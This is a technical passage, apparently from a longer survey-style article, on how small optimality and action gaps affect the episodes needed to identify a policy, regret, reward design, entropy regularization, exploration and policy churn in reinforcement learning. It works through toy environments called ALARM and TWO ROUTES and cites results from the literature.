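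That environment comes from Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, which measures difficulty in a more explicit way. For each step of the episode, their measure has a term of the form

the smallest achievable value of: max over states and actions of 1 / (w × Δ²)

where w is the probability that an exploring agent visits the state and takes the action at that step, and Δ is the action's gap. Bob picks the exploration policy that makes the worst entry as small as possible. Their algorithm, MOCA, tries to reach each state as quickly as it can, estimates each action's return by trying it, and discards actions that are clearly worse. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to this measure, apart from logarithmic factors and lower-order terms.

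Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 halves the action gaps, to 0.005 before discounting in TWO ROUTES and to 1 in ALARM. Bob can use each route half the time, so w is 0.5 and the term is 1/(0.5 × 0.005²) = 80,000. In ALARM he can take each action in half the alarms, so w is 0.0025 and the term is 400. The measure omits constant factors, so only the ratio between the two terms, 200, is meaningful. This ratio agrees with the ratio between the two lower bounds.

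The visits here are by an agent trying to learn, and they can be very different from the visits in the start-state gap, which are by a policy Alice has ranked. Suppose ALARM also has a test button in the start state, which always sets off the alarm. Alice doesn't want Bob to press it, so pressing earns −1 and waiting earns 1. The largest start-state gap is still 0.0095, because Bob could wait and then respond wrongly to the rare real alarm. But now he can press the button whenever he wants to practise, and with noiseless rewards he needs only two episodes to compare the responses to the alarm.

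Wagenmaker and colleagues use an environment of this kind to show that a learner who avoids losing reward can be slow to identify the best policy. The better first action leads to a certain state with probability p, and the worse one always leads there. A learner that mostly takes the better action needs on the order of 1/(pΔ²) episodes to find the right action in that state. Their algorithm, MOCA, deliberately takes the worse first action and needs on the order of 1/Δ². At p = 0.005, the difference is a factor of 200.

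### Regret counts lost reward

Regret is the total over K episodes of the optimal policy's value minus the value of the policy that Bob actually followed. It depends on the gap differently from identification. To be confident enough to stop trying a worse option, Bob needs about log(K)/Δ² trials of it, and each trial costs him Δ. His regret is therefore about

(log(K)/Δ²) × Δ = log(K)/Δ

Halving Δ quadruples the number of trials but halves the cost of each one, so the regret only doubles.

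Bob loses 0.0095 on each of the 54,000 trials of route B, or about 510 in total. If he starts with the wrong response in ALARM with noiseless rewards, he also loses 0.0095 per episode, but he discovers his mistake at the first alarm. The first alarm takes 200 episodes on average, so he loses about 1.9 in total.

A limit on regret also limits how often Bob behaves unacceptably. If he follows a deterministic policy in each episode, every episode with an unacceptable policy adds at least the start-state gap G to his regret, so a total regret of R allows at most R/G such episodes. If R is about log(K)/G, the limit is about log(K)/G² episodes, which is the inverse-square law again. Whether Alice should be satisfied with low regret depends on how bad those episodes are for her.

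*Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) proves that, in larger environments, regret can grow as slowly as log(K) times a multiplier that depends on the gaps. The main part of this multiplier is H³ times the sum of 1/Δ over all suboptimal actions in all states. The paper also shows that, for any choice of gaps within a certain range, there is an environment in which every learner that performs reasonably well everywhere has a regret of at least about log(K) times the sum of H²/Δ. The dependence on each 1/Δ is therefore unavoidable in general, although it remains open whether the extra factor of H in the first bound is necessary.

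The upper bound has a second part, equal to H³ times the number of optimal state-action pairs, divided by the smallest positive action gap. This part comes from the way the algorithm explores.

### The extra cost of optimism

Many algorithms with regret guarantees are optimistic. They add a bonus to the estimated value of each action, large enough that the total is very likely to exceed the true value, and then take the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the action has been tried, so the algorithm eventually stops choosing actions that perform poorly.

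Simchowitz and Jamieson show that optimism can lead to far too much exploration. They construct two-step environments with S states in which one state has a tiny gap and every other gap is at least 1/2. The sum of 1/Δ is on the order of S plus one over the tiny gap, but the optimistic algorithms then in use have a regret of at least about S divided by the tiny gap. With 100 states and a smallest gap of 0.001, the sum is on the order of 1,000 and the regret is at least on the order of 100,000.

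*Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (Xu, Ma and Du, 2021) uses a simplified example to show why an optimistic learner can be slow to reject a slightly worse action. From the starting state, one action leads to a state worth 1/2 + Δ. The other leads at random to one of about S states, each worth 1/2 and each with an obvious best action. The learner gives each of those states its own exploration bonus, and the average bonus has to fall below Δ before it can reject the second action. That takes about 1/Δ² visits to each state, or S/Δ² in all. Each attempt loses Δ in expected value, so the regret is S/Δ.

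Another method needs fewer attempts. Once the learner knows the best action in each of the S states, it can take the second action repeatedly and average the total reward. It then has to estimate only one number instead of S, so about 1/Δ² attempts are enough. Xu and colleagues built an algorithm, AMB, around this idea and reported that it avoids the extra factor of S when each state has a unique optimal action.

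Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, found that the AMB algorithm truncates its estimates in a way that breaks an equation its proof relies on, and that the proof measures random errors around the wrong average. They corrected both problems and proved a bound for the revised algorithm, which also outperformed the original in their experiments.

The same paper improves the known guarantee for optimistic Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action and does not build a model of the transitions. The earlier bound adds 1 divided by the smallest gap in the environment for every state-action pair. The new bound uses each suboptimal action's own gap, and uses the smallest gap only for the optimal actions. For example, suppose an environment has ten states with four actions each, with one gap of 0.01 and 29 gaps of 1. Without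 the factors that depend on H, the old bound is 40/0.01 = 4,000. The new bound is 1,129, with 129 from the suboptimal actions and 10/0.01 = 1,000 from the optimal ones. The 1,000 is due to the algorithm's optimism, and the new analysis cannot remove it.

A follow-up, *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026), supports the distinction between noisy and noiseless problems. It analyses a version of Q-learning whose bonuses depend on how much the value of the next state varies. In the worst case, the regret still grows as one over the gap. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, the paper's bound grows only as one over the cube root of the smallest gap, so halving that gap raises the bound by about a quarter instead of doubling it.

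All these results assume that the learner can keep separate records for every state. With very many states, one alternative is to describe each state-action pair by d known features and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in them. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that in this setting an existing optimistic algorithm has a regret of at most about

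d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵

where Δ is the smallest positive action gap. They also prove that a broad class of optimistic algorithms cannot improve on the first term, and that no learner can do better than about dH³ log(K)/Δ. So the inverse dependence on the gap remains even when the number of states no longer matters, and abandoning optimism could save at most a factor of d in the first term.

The second term, d⁶H⁵, limits the practical value of this upper bound. With ten features and episodes of 20 steps, it is 3.2 trillion. The term containing the gap is larger only when the smallest gap is below about 0.00000025, so for gaps like 0.0095 the guarantee hardly depends on the gap.

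*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results that hold with a stated confidence, lists gap-based identification with features as almost entirely unexplored. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly, behaves differently.

### Tiny gaps that Bob can ignore

The smallest action gap can also make learning look harder than it is. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, give an example with two decisions. At the first, one action leads to a total reward of c + ε, where c is much larger than ε. The other leads to a second decision, where the two actions earn ε and 0.

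The action gap is c at the first decision and only ε at the second. Earlier regret bounds included a term for each gap, so they were proportional to 1/c + 1/ε, which is 2 + 1,000 when c = 0.5 and ε = 0.001. But Bob doesn't need to learn which action is better at the second decision. After about log(K)/c² episodes, he knows that the first action leading there is a mistake and can avoid it. Dann and colleagues compare this to a driver who runs a red light at a busy crossing. How the driver steers afterwards may slightly change the severity of the crash, but a learner only has to discover that it should stop at the light.

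The start-state gap is the better guide here. Both policies that start with the right action earn c + ε, whatever they would do at the second decision, so if Alice accepts both, the start-state gap is c. In this example the smallest action gap is tiny and the start-state gap is large, the reverse of ALARM.

Dann and colleagues formalize this idea as the return gap. For a state-action pair that Bob can reach after making at least one mistake, counting the action itself, the return gap is the larger of two numbers. One is the pair's own action gap. The other is the smallest expected total of action gaps along the way to the pair, divided by H. The expectation assumes that Bob reaches the pair having made a mistake, and the minimum is over all policies that can reach it that way. For the worst action in the example, the return gap is about (c + ε)/2, or 0.25 instead of 0.001. If Bob can reach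 a pair only by acting optimally, its return gap is zero and the pair drops out of the bound.

An existing optimistic algorithm provably has regret of at most about log(K) times a sum of terms inversely proportional to the return gaps. When transitions are deterministic, the bound is log(K) times the sum of H/L over state-action pairs, where L is the difference between the optimal return and the best return of any policy that reaches the pair after a mistake. If Alice accepts every policy with the optimal return, no L can be smaller than the start-state gap. A wide start-state gap therefore guarantees low regret in a deterministic environment, even if some action gaps are tiny.

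This guarantee does not hold when transitions are random. In ALARM, the start-state gap shrinks as the alarm becomes less likely, but the return gap does not, because it is conditional on reaching the pair.

Their lower bound for regret resembles the one for identification, but it measures the reward Bob loses instead of the episodes he uses, and it considers only rivals that look exactly the same to an agent following any of the optimal policies. Bob can exclude other rivals without losing reward, since he learns about them while behaving optimally.

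### When several policies are acceptable

Alice's acceptable set may contain several policies, and the strict version of her task requires them to tie. If policies A and A′ tie, some decision processes that are almost identical to the true one make A slightly better, and others make A′ slightly better. A learner who has to name an exactly optimal policy, and be right 95 percent of the time in every process, can therefore never gather enough data to name either.

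Kone and Jamieson exclude this case by assuming a single optimal policy. According to *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm* (2022), all the bandit literature on identification at a fixed confidence also assumes a unique best option. The assumption is stricter in a full environment, because policies that differ only in states they never visit also tie, like the 4⁸¹ policies that follow the same path in the ten-by-ten grid.

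One solution is to let Bob name any policy whose value is within some tolerance of optimal. If the tolerance is smaller than the start-state gap, every deterministic policy that qualifies is acceptable, so the number of episodes needed depends directly on that gap. Steier reports that, in the worst case, finding a policy within ε of optimal takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, four actions, 20 steps and a start-state gap of 0.0095, which becomes 0.00475 after rescaling the rewards, the formula gives about 14 billion episodes. ALARM shows how many fewer episodes an individual problem can need.

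Wagenmaker and colleagues combine the two approaches. They set the gap of tied optimal actions to zero, so the experience needed to examine those actions depends on the tolerance instead of the gap. Clearly worse actions still take little experience to rule out.

Ties can also increase regret. Xu and colleagues prove that, in some environments, every learner incurs extra regret proportional to the number of tied optimal actions divided by the smallest gap. For example, a series of forks might lead to many rooms. All the actions within a room give the same reward, and one room gives slightly more than the others. Only the few choices on the way to that room have a positive gap, but any action in any room might be the best, so the learner has to check them all.

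Alice may only need Bob to find a policy that is good enough, not the best one. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies a learner that must either find a policy whose value reaches a given threshold or report that none exists. Their algorithm alternates between exploring until it has a promising candidate and running that candidate repeatedly until its average return is reliably above the threshold.

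As the required confidence, 1 − δ, rises, the number of episodes grows as log(1/δ) multiplied by about H²/(V* − μ)², where V* is the optimal value and μ is the threshold. This multiplier does not otherwise depend on the number of states or actions, because the final check measures only one policy's average return. Finding a candidate policy still takes longer in a larger environment. Several policies may pass the check, and ties between them don't matter.

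| | What the learner has to do | More than one optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kone and Jamieson | Name an optimal policy | Excluded |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Name a policy within a tolerance | Allowed; the tolerance sets the cost of tied actions |
| Simchowitz and Jamieson | Keep regret low | Allowed; more optimal actions raise the bound |
| Xu and colleagues | Keep regret low | Allowed; tied actions cost extra |
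| Dann and colleagues | Keep regret low | Allowed, but optimistic learners may then miss the lower bound |
| Li and Cheung | Name a policy above a threshold | Allowed |

Alice can set the threshold anywhere between V*, the value of the acceptable policies, and the value of the best unacceptable policy, which is lower by the optimality gap. She should set it close to the lower value, because the learner needs more experience as the threshold approaches V*, and an infinite amount when the threshold equals V*.

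In TWO ROUTES, Alice would put the threshold just above 0, the value of route B. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) gives the corresponding lower bound for a single choice with normally distributed noise of variance 1. As δ becomes small, the number of trials is at least (2/Δ²) log(1/δ), where Δ is the amount by which the best option exceeds the threshold. Here 2/Δ² is 2/0.01² = 20,000, a quarter of the 80,000 for comparing the routes when Bob knows neither value. Bob needs less experience because Alice has already told him what route B is worth.

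The saving depends on the accuracy of her model. If the routes succeed slightly less often than she thinks, with probabilities of 0.499 and 0.494, route A is still better by the same margin. But its average reward is −0.002, which is below the threshold, so a learner that works correctly will report that no good policy exists. If the probabilities are 0.510 and 0.505, both routes pass and Bob may settle on route B.

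## Does a small gap matter if the agent loses little by choosing wrongly?

A small gap matters little if the reward measures how bad a mistake is. In TWO ROUTES, Bob needs about 108,000 episodes to be 95 percent sure which route is better, but if he guesses wrongly and always takes route B, he loses only 0.0095 of reward per episode, so running that many episodes would be a waste of effort. But a reward from Alice's linear program does not measure how bad a mistake is, so this argument does not apply to it.

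### Why near-ties cost little reward

In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Farahmand set out to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their estimates of action values are still poor. In one test, a random walk on a 500-state chain with γ = 0.95, lost reward fell roughly seventyfold each time the estimation error fell tenfold.

Suppose Bob chooses between two actions in a state, and his estimate of each action's value is off by at most η. The two errors together can make the worse action look better only if the action gap, the difference between the true values, is at most 2η. So Bob can choose wrongly only in states with a gap that small, and he loses at most 2η each time. More accurate estimates therefore reduce both how often he chooses wrongly and how much he can lose when he does.

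To get a bound, Farahmand assumes that an optimal agent spends at most a share c · t^ζ of its time in states with a positive action gap of t or less. A larger ζ means fewer near-ties. Then

expected lost reward ≤ C · c · (2η)^(1+ζ)

The coefficient C allows for a learned policy that visits different states from the optimal one. It also includes the discounted number of decisions, so it is at least 20 when γ = 0.95. With C = 20, c = 1, ζ = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 20 × 0.02² = 0.008. Without any assumption about near-ties (ζ = 0), the bound is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, fifty times as large.

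Later work extends the result beyond two actions. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that an agent learning from a fixed dataset gets the same kind of speed-up. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, studies agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each state and a predictive model to choose actions. Errors arise because the network drifts from its last saved copy and because the agent scores actions imperfectly. If the two together shift the scores by at most Λ, wrong choices again occur only where the gap is at most 2Λ, and each loses at most 2Λ. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case showing that the exponent in the resulting bound on one-step loss cannot be improved.

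Some problems have no action gap, and its absence does little harm. If a shop's best order is 100 units, ordering 101 is almost as good, and when quantities are continuous there is always an alternative even closer to the best. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, replace the gap with the rate at which value falls as an action moves away from the best one. If value falls at least quadratically everywhere, and the estimation error changes smoothly enough from one action to the next, a hundred times as much data cuts the estimation error tenfold and the lost reward a hundredfold.

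The agent can expect to lose the most reward when the gap is about as large as the estimation error. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) points out that mistakes are unlikely when the gap is much larger than that, and lose little reward when it is much smaller. With two options, the expected loss is the gap times the probability of choosing wrongly, as *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) notes. After T trials the estimation error is on the order of 1/√T, and *Asymptotically Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification with Variance-Dependent Bounds* (2023) finds that the expected loss is greatest when the gap is of that order too.

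### What the gap of a constructed reward leaves out

All these results measure loss in reward. Whether a small loss in reward is also a small loss for Alice depends on where the reward came from. Algorithm 1 receives no information about how bad the unacceptable policies are, so a small loss in the reward it constructs could be a large loss for Alice.

Suppose two designers face ALARM. Ignoring the alarm spoils a tray of biscuits at one site and floods a town at the other. Both designers enter the same transition probabilities and acceptable policy, so they get the same reward function and the same gap of 0.0095. The size of the gap therefore doesn't indicate how much harm ignoring the alarm would do.

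The gap in ALARM does reflect how often the decision comes up, which matters for harm too. If each ignored alarm costs Alice L dollars, a policy of ignoring alarms costs her 0.005 × L per episode on average. But the reward limits cap the difference in reward between the two responses at 2, however large L is.

In TWO ROUTES, the gap may be unrelated to Alice's reasons for wanting Bob to take route A. She might want this because route B crosses a nature reserve. Since she can reward only outcomes, she uses a slight difference in success rates to steer Bob onto route A. The gap of 0.0095 measures that difference and leaves out the damage to the reserve, which happens on every trip along route B.

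Abel and colleagues therefore propose judging Bob by the task instead of the reward. Bob has solved the task once he finds an acceptable policy. Until then, Alice can measure his progress by how far his policy is from the nearest acceptable one.

Some training methods make the discrepancy worse by design. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) train a classifier to choose actions and weight each mistake by the estimated action gap. If the classifier can't be right in every state, it concentrates on those where a wrong choice loses the most reward. This is sensible if the reward reflects how much each mistake matters. But if Alice's most important decision has an action gap of 0.01 and a trivial one has a gap of 1, the method gives a mistake on the trivial decision a hundred times more weight.

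### The near-optimality rule

Learning algorithms are often guaranteed to return a policy whose value is within some tolerance e of optimal. If the learner returns a deterministic policy and the realizing reward has start-state gap G, this guarantee ensures an acceptable policy exactly when e < G.

The proof takes two steps. Let V* be the value of the acceptable policies.

- If e < G, every unacceptable policy has a value of at most V* − G, which is below V* − e. None of them meets the promise, so the learner must return an acceptable policy.
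- If e ≥ G, the best unacceptable policy has a value of exactly V* − G, which is at least V* − e. It meets the promise, so the promise does not rule it out.

In ALARM, always stopping has a value of 0.00475 and always continuing has a value of −0.00475. The gap is 0.0095, so a learner accurate to within 0.01 may return either policy, even though 0.01 is only one four-thousandth of the range that start-state values can span at this discount factor. If the learner returns "always continue", Bob ignores the alarm every time it goes off, which is about 5,000 times in a million episodes. A tolerance of 0.009 would prevent this.

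A learner can meet the 0.01 guarantee without finding out what happens when it stops or continues after an alarm. The two responses differ in start-state value by at most 1.9 times the alarm probability. Once the learner has established that this probability is at most 0.0052, the wrong response can lower the start-state value by at most 0.01, so the learner can finish without trying either action. Other learners may do better than their guarantee, and with noiseless rewards two alarms are enough to reveal the right response. But Alice cannot infer from the guarantee alone that Bob has learned the right response.

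Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, build the rule into the design problem. They look for the smallest change to an existing reward function that makes every deterministic policy within a chosen tolerance of optimal admissible, their word for acceptable. In environments where actions do not affect transitions, they give an exact solution, in which the approved action in each state earns more than every alternative by at least

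tolerance / (discounted visits to the state)

ALARM is a case of this kind, because both responses to the alarm end the episode. A tolerance of 0.01 requires a reward difference of 0.01 / 0.00475, or about 2.1, but rewards limited to between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

### Lost reward and the designer's loss

Suppose Bob estimates the difference in value between an acceptable and an unacceptable policy, and his estimate is normally distributed around the true gap G with a standard deviation of 0.01. (In TWO ROUTES, he reaches this accuracy after about 18,000 trials of each route.) He follows whichever policy looks better. Let D be the designer's loss when he follows the unacceptable one, say 1,000 in whatever units Alice uses. If he chooses wrongly with probability p, his expected loss of reward is G × p and the designer's expected loss is D × p.

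| Start-state gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected lost reward | Expected designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.003% | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 0.00046 | 23 |
| 0.0095 | 17% | 0.0016 | 171 |
| 0.0075 | 23% | 0.0017 | 227 |
| 0.001 | 46% | 0.00046 | 460 |
| 0.0001 | 49.6% | 0.00005 | 496 |

As the gap shrinks, Bob's expected lost reward rises, peaks at a gap of about 0.0075, and then falls towards zero. The chance that he chooses wrongly keeps rising towards 1/2, so Alice's expected loss rises towards D/2. Bob's expected lost reward is the same at gaps of 0.02 and 0.001, but Alice's expected loss is twenty times greater at 0.001. Someone who monitors only Bob's reward would miss this difference.

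More data reduces expected lost reward faster than it reduces the chance of a wrong choice. *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2022) considers many problems whose success rates come from a smooth distribution, so some are near-ties by chance. After n trials, these near-ties contribute on the order of 1/n to expected lost reward and 1/√n to the chance of a wrong choice. A hundred times as many trials therefore cuts the first contribution about a hundredfold but the second only about tenfold.

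If the error is systematic, more data may not help at all. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step environment in which the agent's reward model is permanently off by η and everything else about its training is perfect. However long the agent trains, its loss never falls much below 2γη, which is 0.019 for η = 0.01. This is still a small loss of reward. But if Bob permanently undervalues route A by 0.005 and overvalues route B by 0.005, the combined error of 0.01 exceeds the gap of 0.0095, so he takes route B on every trip and Alice suffers the full loss D each time.

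In ALARM, the action gap stays at 2, but Bob's choice still approaches a coin toss as alarms become rarer, because he is less likely to have seen one. Over 100 episodes, he has a 61 percent chance of never seeing an alarm, which would leave him with no evidence about how to respond. If alarms are ten times rarer, this chance rises to 95 percent. Alice's expected loss per episode falls as alarms become rarer, which supports the view that a small optimality gap is harmless. But her expected loss when an alarm sounds does not fall, and for a flood alarm that may be the loss she cares about.

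### When rewards measure real costs

A small gap is harmless if the designer's loss is never more than a moderate multiple k of the lost reward. The designer then loses at most k × e from a policy within e of optimal, whether or not that policy is on any list of acceptable policies. A shop whose reward is its profit in dollars meets this condition with k = 1.

Medical trials are another example, where the reward is the patients' health and the gap is the difference in average outcome between two treatments. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) suggests setting the tolerance at the minimum clinically important difference, which clinicians already specify when they plan a trial. Citing work by Manski and Tetenov, it adds that trials designed to meet such a tolerance can be much smaller than those designed for conventional statistical tests.

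Conventional tests can lead to greater losses than their error rates suggest, because those rates are calculated for one chosen difference between treatments and the expected loss can be greatest at another. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) gives an example of a test with a 20 percent chance of missing a true improvement of 0.10. The expected loss at that improvement is 0.02, but it reaches 0.0338 for smaller improvements, which the test misses more often. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a similar example of a trial with 145 patients per treatment. The loss from a standard test peaks at a difference of about 0.08, where the test leads to the wrong treatment about 60 percent of the time. Very small differences do little harm in these trials because patients who get the worse treatment are only slightly worse off.

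For a constructed reward, k must be at least D/G for the best unacceptable policy, which is about 105,000 when D = 1,000 and G = 0.0095. If Alice knows that Bob is within 0.01 of optimal, she can then conclude only that her loss is at most about 1,050. This doesn't help her, because she already knew she would lose 1,000 under this policy.

Many designers care about both the agent's performance and which actions it may take. A delivery company, for example, may want to limit fuel costs and also forbid certain streets. Banihashem and colleagues measure performance with the original reward and treat the list of admissible actions as a constraint. They trade off the agent's performance under the original reward against the size of the reward change needed to enforce the constraint.

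### Letting acceptable policies differ in value

The looser version of the task, which Abel and colleagues call the "range" version, lets acceptable policies differ in value. This makes no difference in ALARM or TWO ROUTES, because each has only one acceptable policy, but it can help a great deal in larger tasks.

Suppose again that Alice accepts every policy in the two-step environment except bb, and gives 1 for a and −1 for b. The worst acceptable policy, ba, beats bb by only 1.9, but the near-optimality rule depends on the difference of 3.9 between the best policy, aa, and the best unacceptable one, bb. A learner that comes within 3 of optimal is therefore sure to return an acceptable policy, even if that policy is ba.

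When acceptable policies earn different rewards, lost reward overstates the harm of following some of them. For example, Bob loses 2 by following ba instead of aa, but Alice does not mind. A learner may also spend a long time finding the acceptable policy that earns the most, although Alice would have been happy with any of them.

If Alice only needs a near-optimal Bob to be acceptable, she can relax the task further. Banihashem and colleagues require every near-optimal policy to be admissible, but they allow an admissible policy to rank below an inadmissible one. This makes even the XOR task solvable, although it has no solution under the strict or range version. In that task, Alice accepts ab and ba. She can give 1 for a and −1 for b in the first state, and the reverse in the second. The policy ab is then worth 1.95, while the unacceptable policies aa and bb are worth 0.05 and −0.05, so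 any learner that comes within 1.8 of optimal must return ab. The other acceptable policy, ba, ranks last, so Bob can no longer choose between the two acceptable policies.

Finding such a reward is easy if Alice has a short list of acceptable policies and no existing reward to preserve. She can run the linear program once for each policy, treating it as the only acceptable one, and keep the reward with the largest gap. Policies that differ only in states they never visit must count as one. The problem becomes hard when she instead specifies the allowed actions in each state, which can permit exponentially many policies, and wants the smallest change to an existing reward. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding a change close to the smallest is NP-hard. They instead use a local search that picks one admissible policy and makes every near-optimal policy agree with it in the states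 it visits. Committing to one policy increases the size of the change by at most an amount proportional to the tolerance divided by the smallest positive visit frequency of any state, so rarely visited states weaken this guarantee as well.

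## How do exploration, regularization and neural networks change what is learned?

Alice's linear program compares deterministic policies by their exact values, but most practical training methods optimize something else. Some add a bonus for acting randomly, some take random actions throughout training, and most large systems replace exact values with a neural network's estimates. When the gap is small, any of these can leave Bob undecided between an acceptable and an unacceptable policy, or lead him to the unacceptable one.

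### A bonus for randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to a temperature α times the entropy of the agent's choice of action. Entropy measures randomness, so it is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it takes all actions equally often.

Suppose two actions differ in value by Δ, and Bob takes the worse one with probability p. This costs him pΔ on average and earns a bonus of α × [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]. His total is highest where a small change in p makes no difference, which happens when

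Δ = α × log((1 − p)/p)

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/α))

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) gives the general form, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(value/α). The table shows how often Bob takes the worse action in the two environments with a start-state gap of 0.0095.

| Temperature | Route B in TWO ROUTES | Continuing after an alarm in ALARM |
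|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.01 | 28% | Practically never |
| 0.001 | 0.007% | Practically never |

At a temperature of 0.1, Bob keeps taking route B even with more experience, because a nearly even mixture of the two routes is the best policy when the bonus is included. The same temperature does no harm in ALARM, where the action gap is 2. For Bob to take route A 95 percent of the time, the temperature must be at most about 0.0032. Alice could instead multiply all the rewards by 100, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100.

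She could also tell Bob to always take his more probable action once training is over. This gives route A at every temperature in TWO ROUTES, but it does not always work, because the bonus also applies to future decisions. A state with k equally good actions is worth an extra α log k. Suppose route B includes one more decision, a step after the start, between two actions with identical effects. At a temperature of 0.1, this adds 0.95 × 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.066, to the value of route B. That is seven times the gap, so Bob now takes route B 64 percent of the time, and always taking his more probable action would put him on the wrong route.

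Developers of language models usually replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a starting model. Each action's probability is then proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(value/α). If the starting model takes route B 90 percent of the time, training with α = 0.1 lowers that share only to 89 percent. If the starting model ignores 90 percent of alarms, the same training lowers the share ignored to about two in 100 million.

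### Exploration that never stops

Many agents take a random action on a fixed share ε of their steps and the action that looks best on the rest. The best policy for such an agent can differ from the best deterministic policy.

Suppose Bob can walk to a goal along a ledge or take a detour. On the ledge he can walk on, which earns 1, or step off, which earns −1. Either action ends the episode. The detour earns 0.99 one step after the start, whatever he does there. Alice wants him to take the ledge and walk on, which is worth 0.95. The detour is worth 0.9405, so the gap is 0.0095 again.

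If Bob picks one of the two actions at random on 5 percent of his steps, he steps off the ledge 2.5 percent of the time, and the ledge earns 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95 on average. Discounted to the start, that is 0.9025, less than the detour's 0.9405. The detour is better for him whenever he picks at random on more than 1 percent of his steps.

Whether Bob learns to take the detour depends on what he estimates. Q-learning estimates each action's value as if he will act optimally afterwards, so he learns that the ledge is worth 0.95, takes it, and keeps falling off during training. A method that averages over his actual behaviour, such as SARSA, values the ledge at 0.9025, so he takes the detour. Kolomeytsev notes the same property in deep V-learning, which fits each state's value to the results of the actions the agent took. With such methods, if the agent sometimes takes an inferior action, the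 learning target differs from the optimal one, even with unlimited data.

If Alice switches off exploration only after training, Bob will keep taking the detour if he has learned to. Reducing ε towards zero during training avoids this. If she plans to leave exploration on, she may prefer the detour herself, depending on how bad a fall would be for her. A wider optimality gap also helps, because random moves act like an error in the transition probabilities and rewards. If the detour earned −1, Bob would choose the ledge at any value of ε.

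An entropy bonus causes less trouble here than uniform exploration. Walking on and stepping off differ in value by 2, so at a temperature of 0.1 Bob would almost never step off.

### Value estimates that keep changing

Agents in large environments usually estimate action values with a neural network. As in Farahmand's analysis, if each estimate is off by at most e, the errors can change Bob's choice only where the action gap is at most 2e. To be sure of choosing correctly, he needs estimates accurate to within 0.00475 in TWO ROUTES, but only to within just under 1 after an alarm in ALARM.

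The resulting loss can exceed the gap if the agent repeats the mistake. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, describe an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns 1 but has an even chance of sending the agent to a permanently bad state. They set the value of that state so that eating once and then always abstaining is worth a small amount δ less than always abstaining. If the agent overestimates the value of eating by slightly more than δ, it eats at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy. It then loses δ/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.9δ at γ = 0.95.

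A neural network's errors also keep changing during training. Updating one entry in a table of values leaves the others alone, but a network uses the same parameters for every state, so each update changes its estimates everywhere. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured in how many states a single update changes the highest-valued action, using agents learning Atari games. They compared each network with a copy that was one update older and found that, for a standard agent called DoubleDQN, the action had changed in about 9 percent of states. At that rate, it changes about a million times in an average state over a full training run. They had informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the highest-valued action to change in 10 percent of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

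Small action gaps partly explain churn. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used advantage learning, which widens the estimated gaps by lowering the estimated values of actions that already look worse. (This can slow learning when the action that looks best is the wrong one. In an 11-state example in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022), advantage learning took 138 iterations to reach the optimal policy, while the ordinary update took 78.) Churn also dropped sharply when only a linear function of the network's features was still learning. Most switches were between actions that do different things, and churn continued when the training data and targets stopped changing. Schaul and colleagues conclude that noisy updates to a deep network are the most likely cause.

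Churn can continue even when an agent scores very well. In Pong, each update still changed about 5 percent of the agent's preferred actions late in training, when its play was arguably optimal. Many of the policies it passed through must have earned almost the same reward. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a high score, but Alice may accept some of those policies and reject others, in which case whether she gets an acceptable one depends on when training happens to stop.

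Some churn is useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many actions. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often performed well without deliberate random actions, but its performance collapsed in most games when they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour. The agent kept most of the benefit with far less churn than usual, when it acted on a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates.

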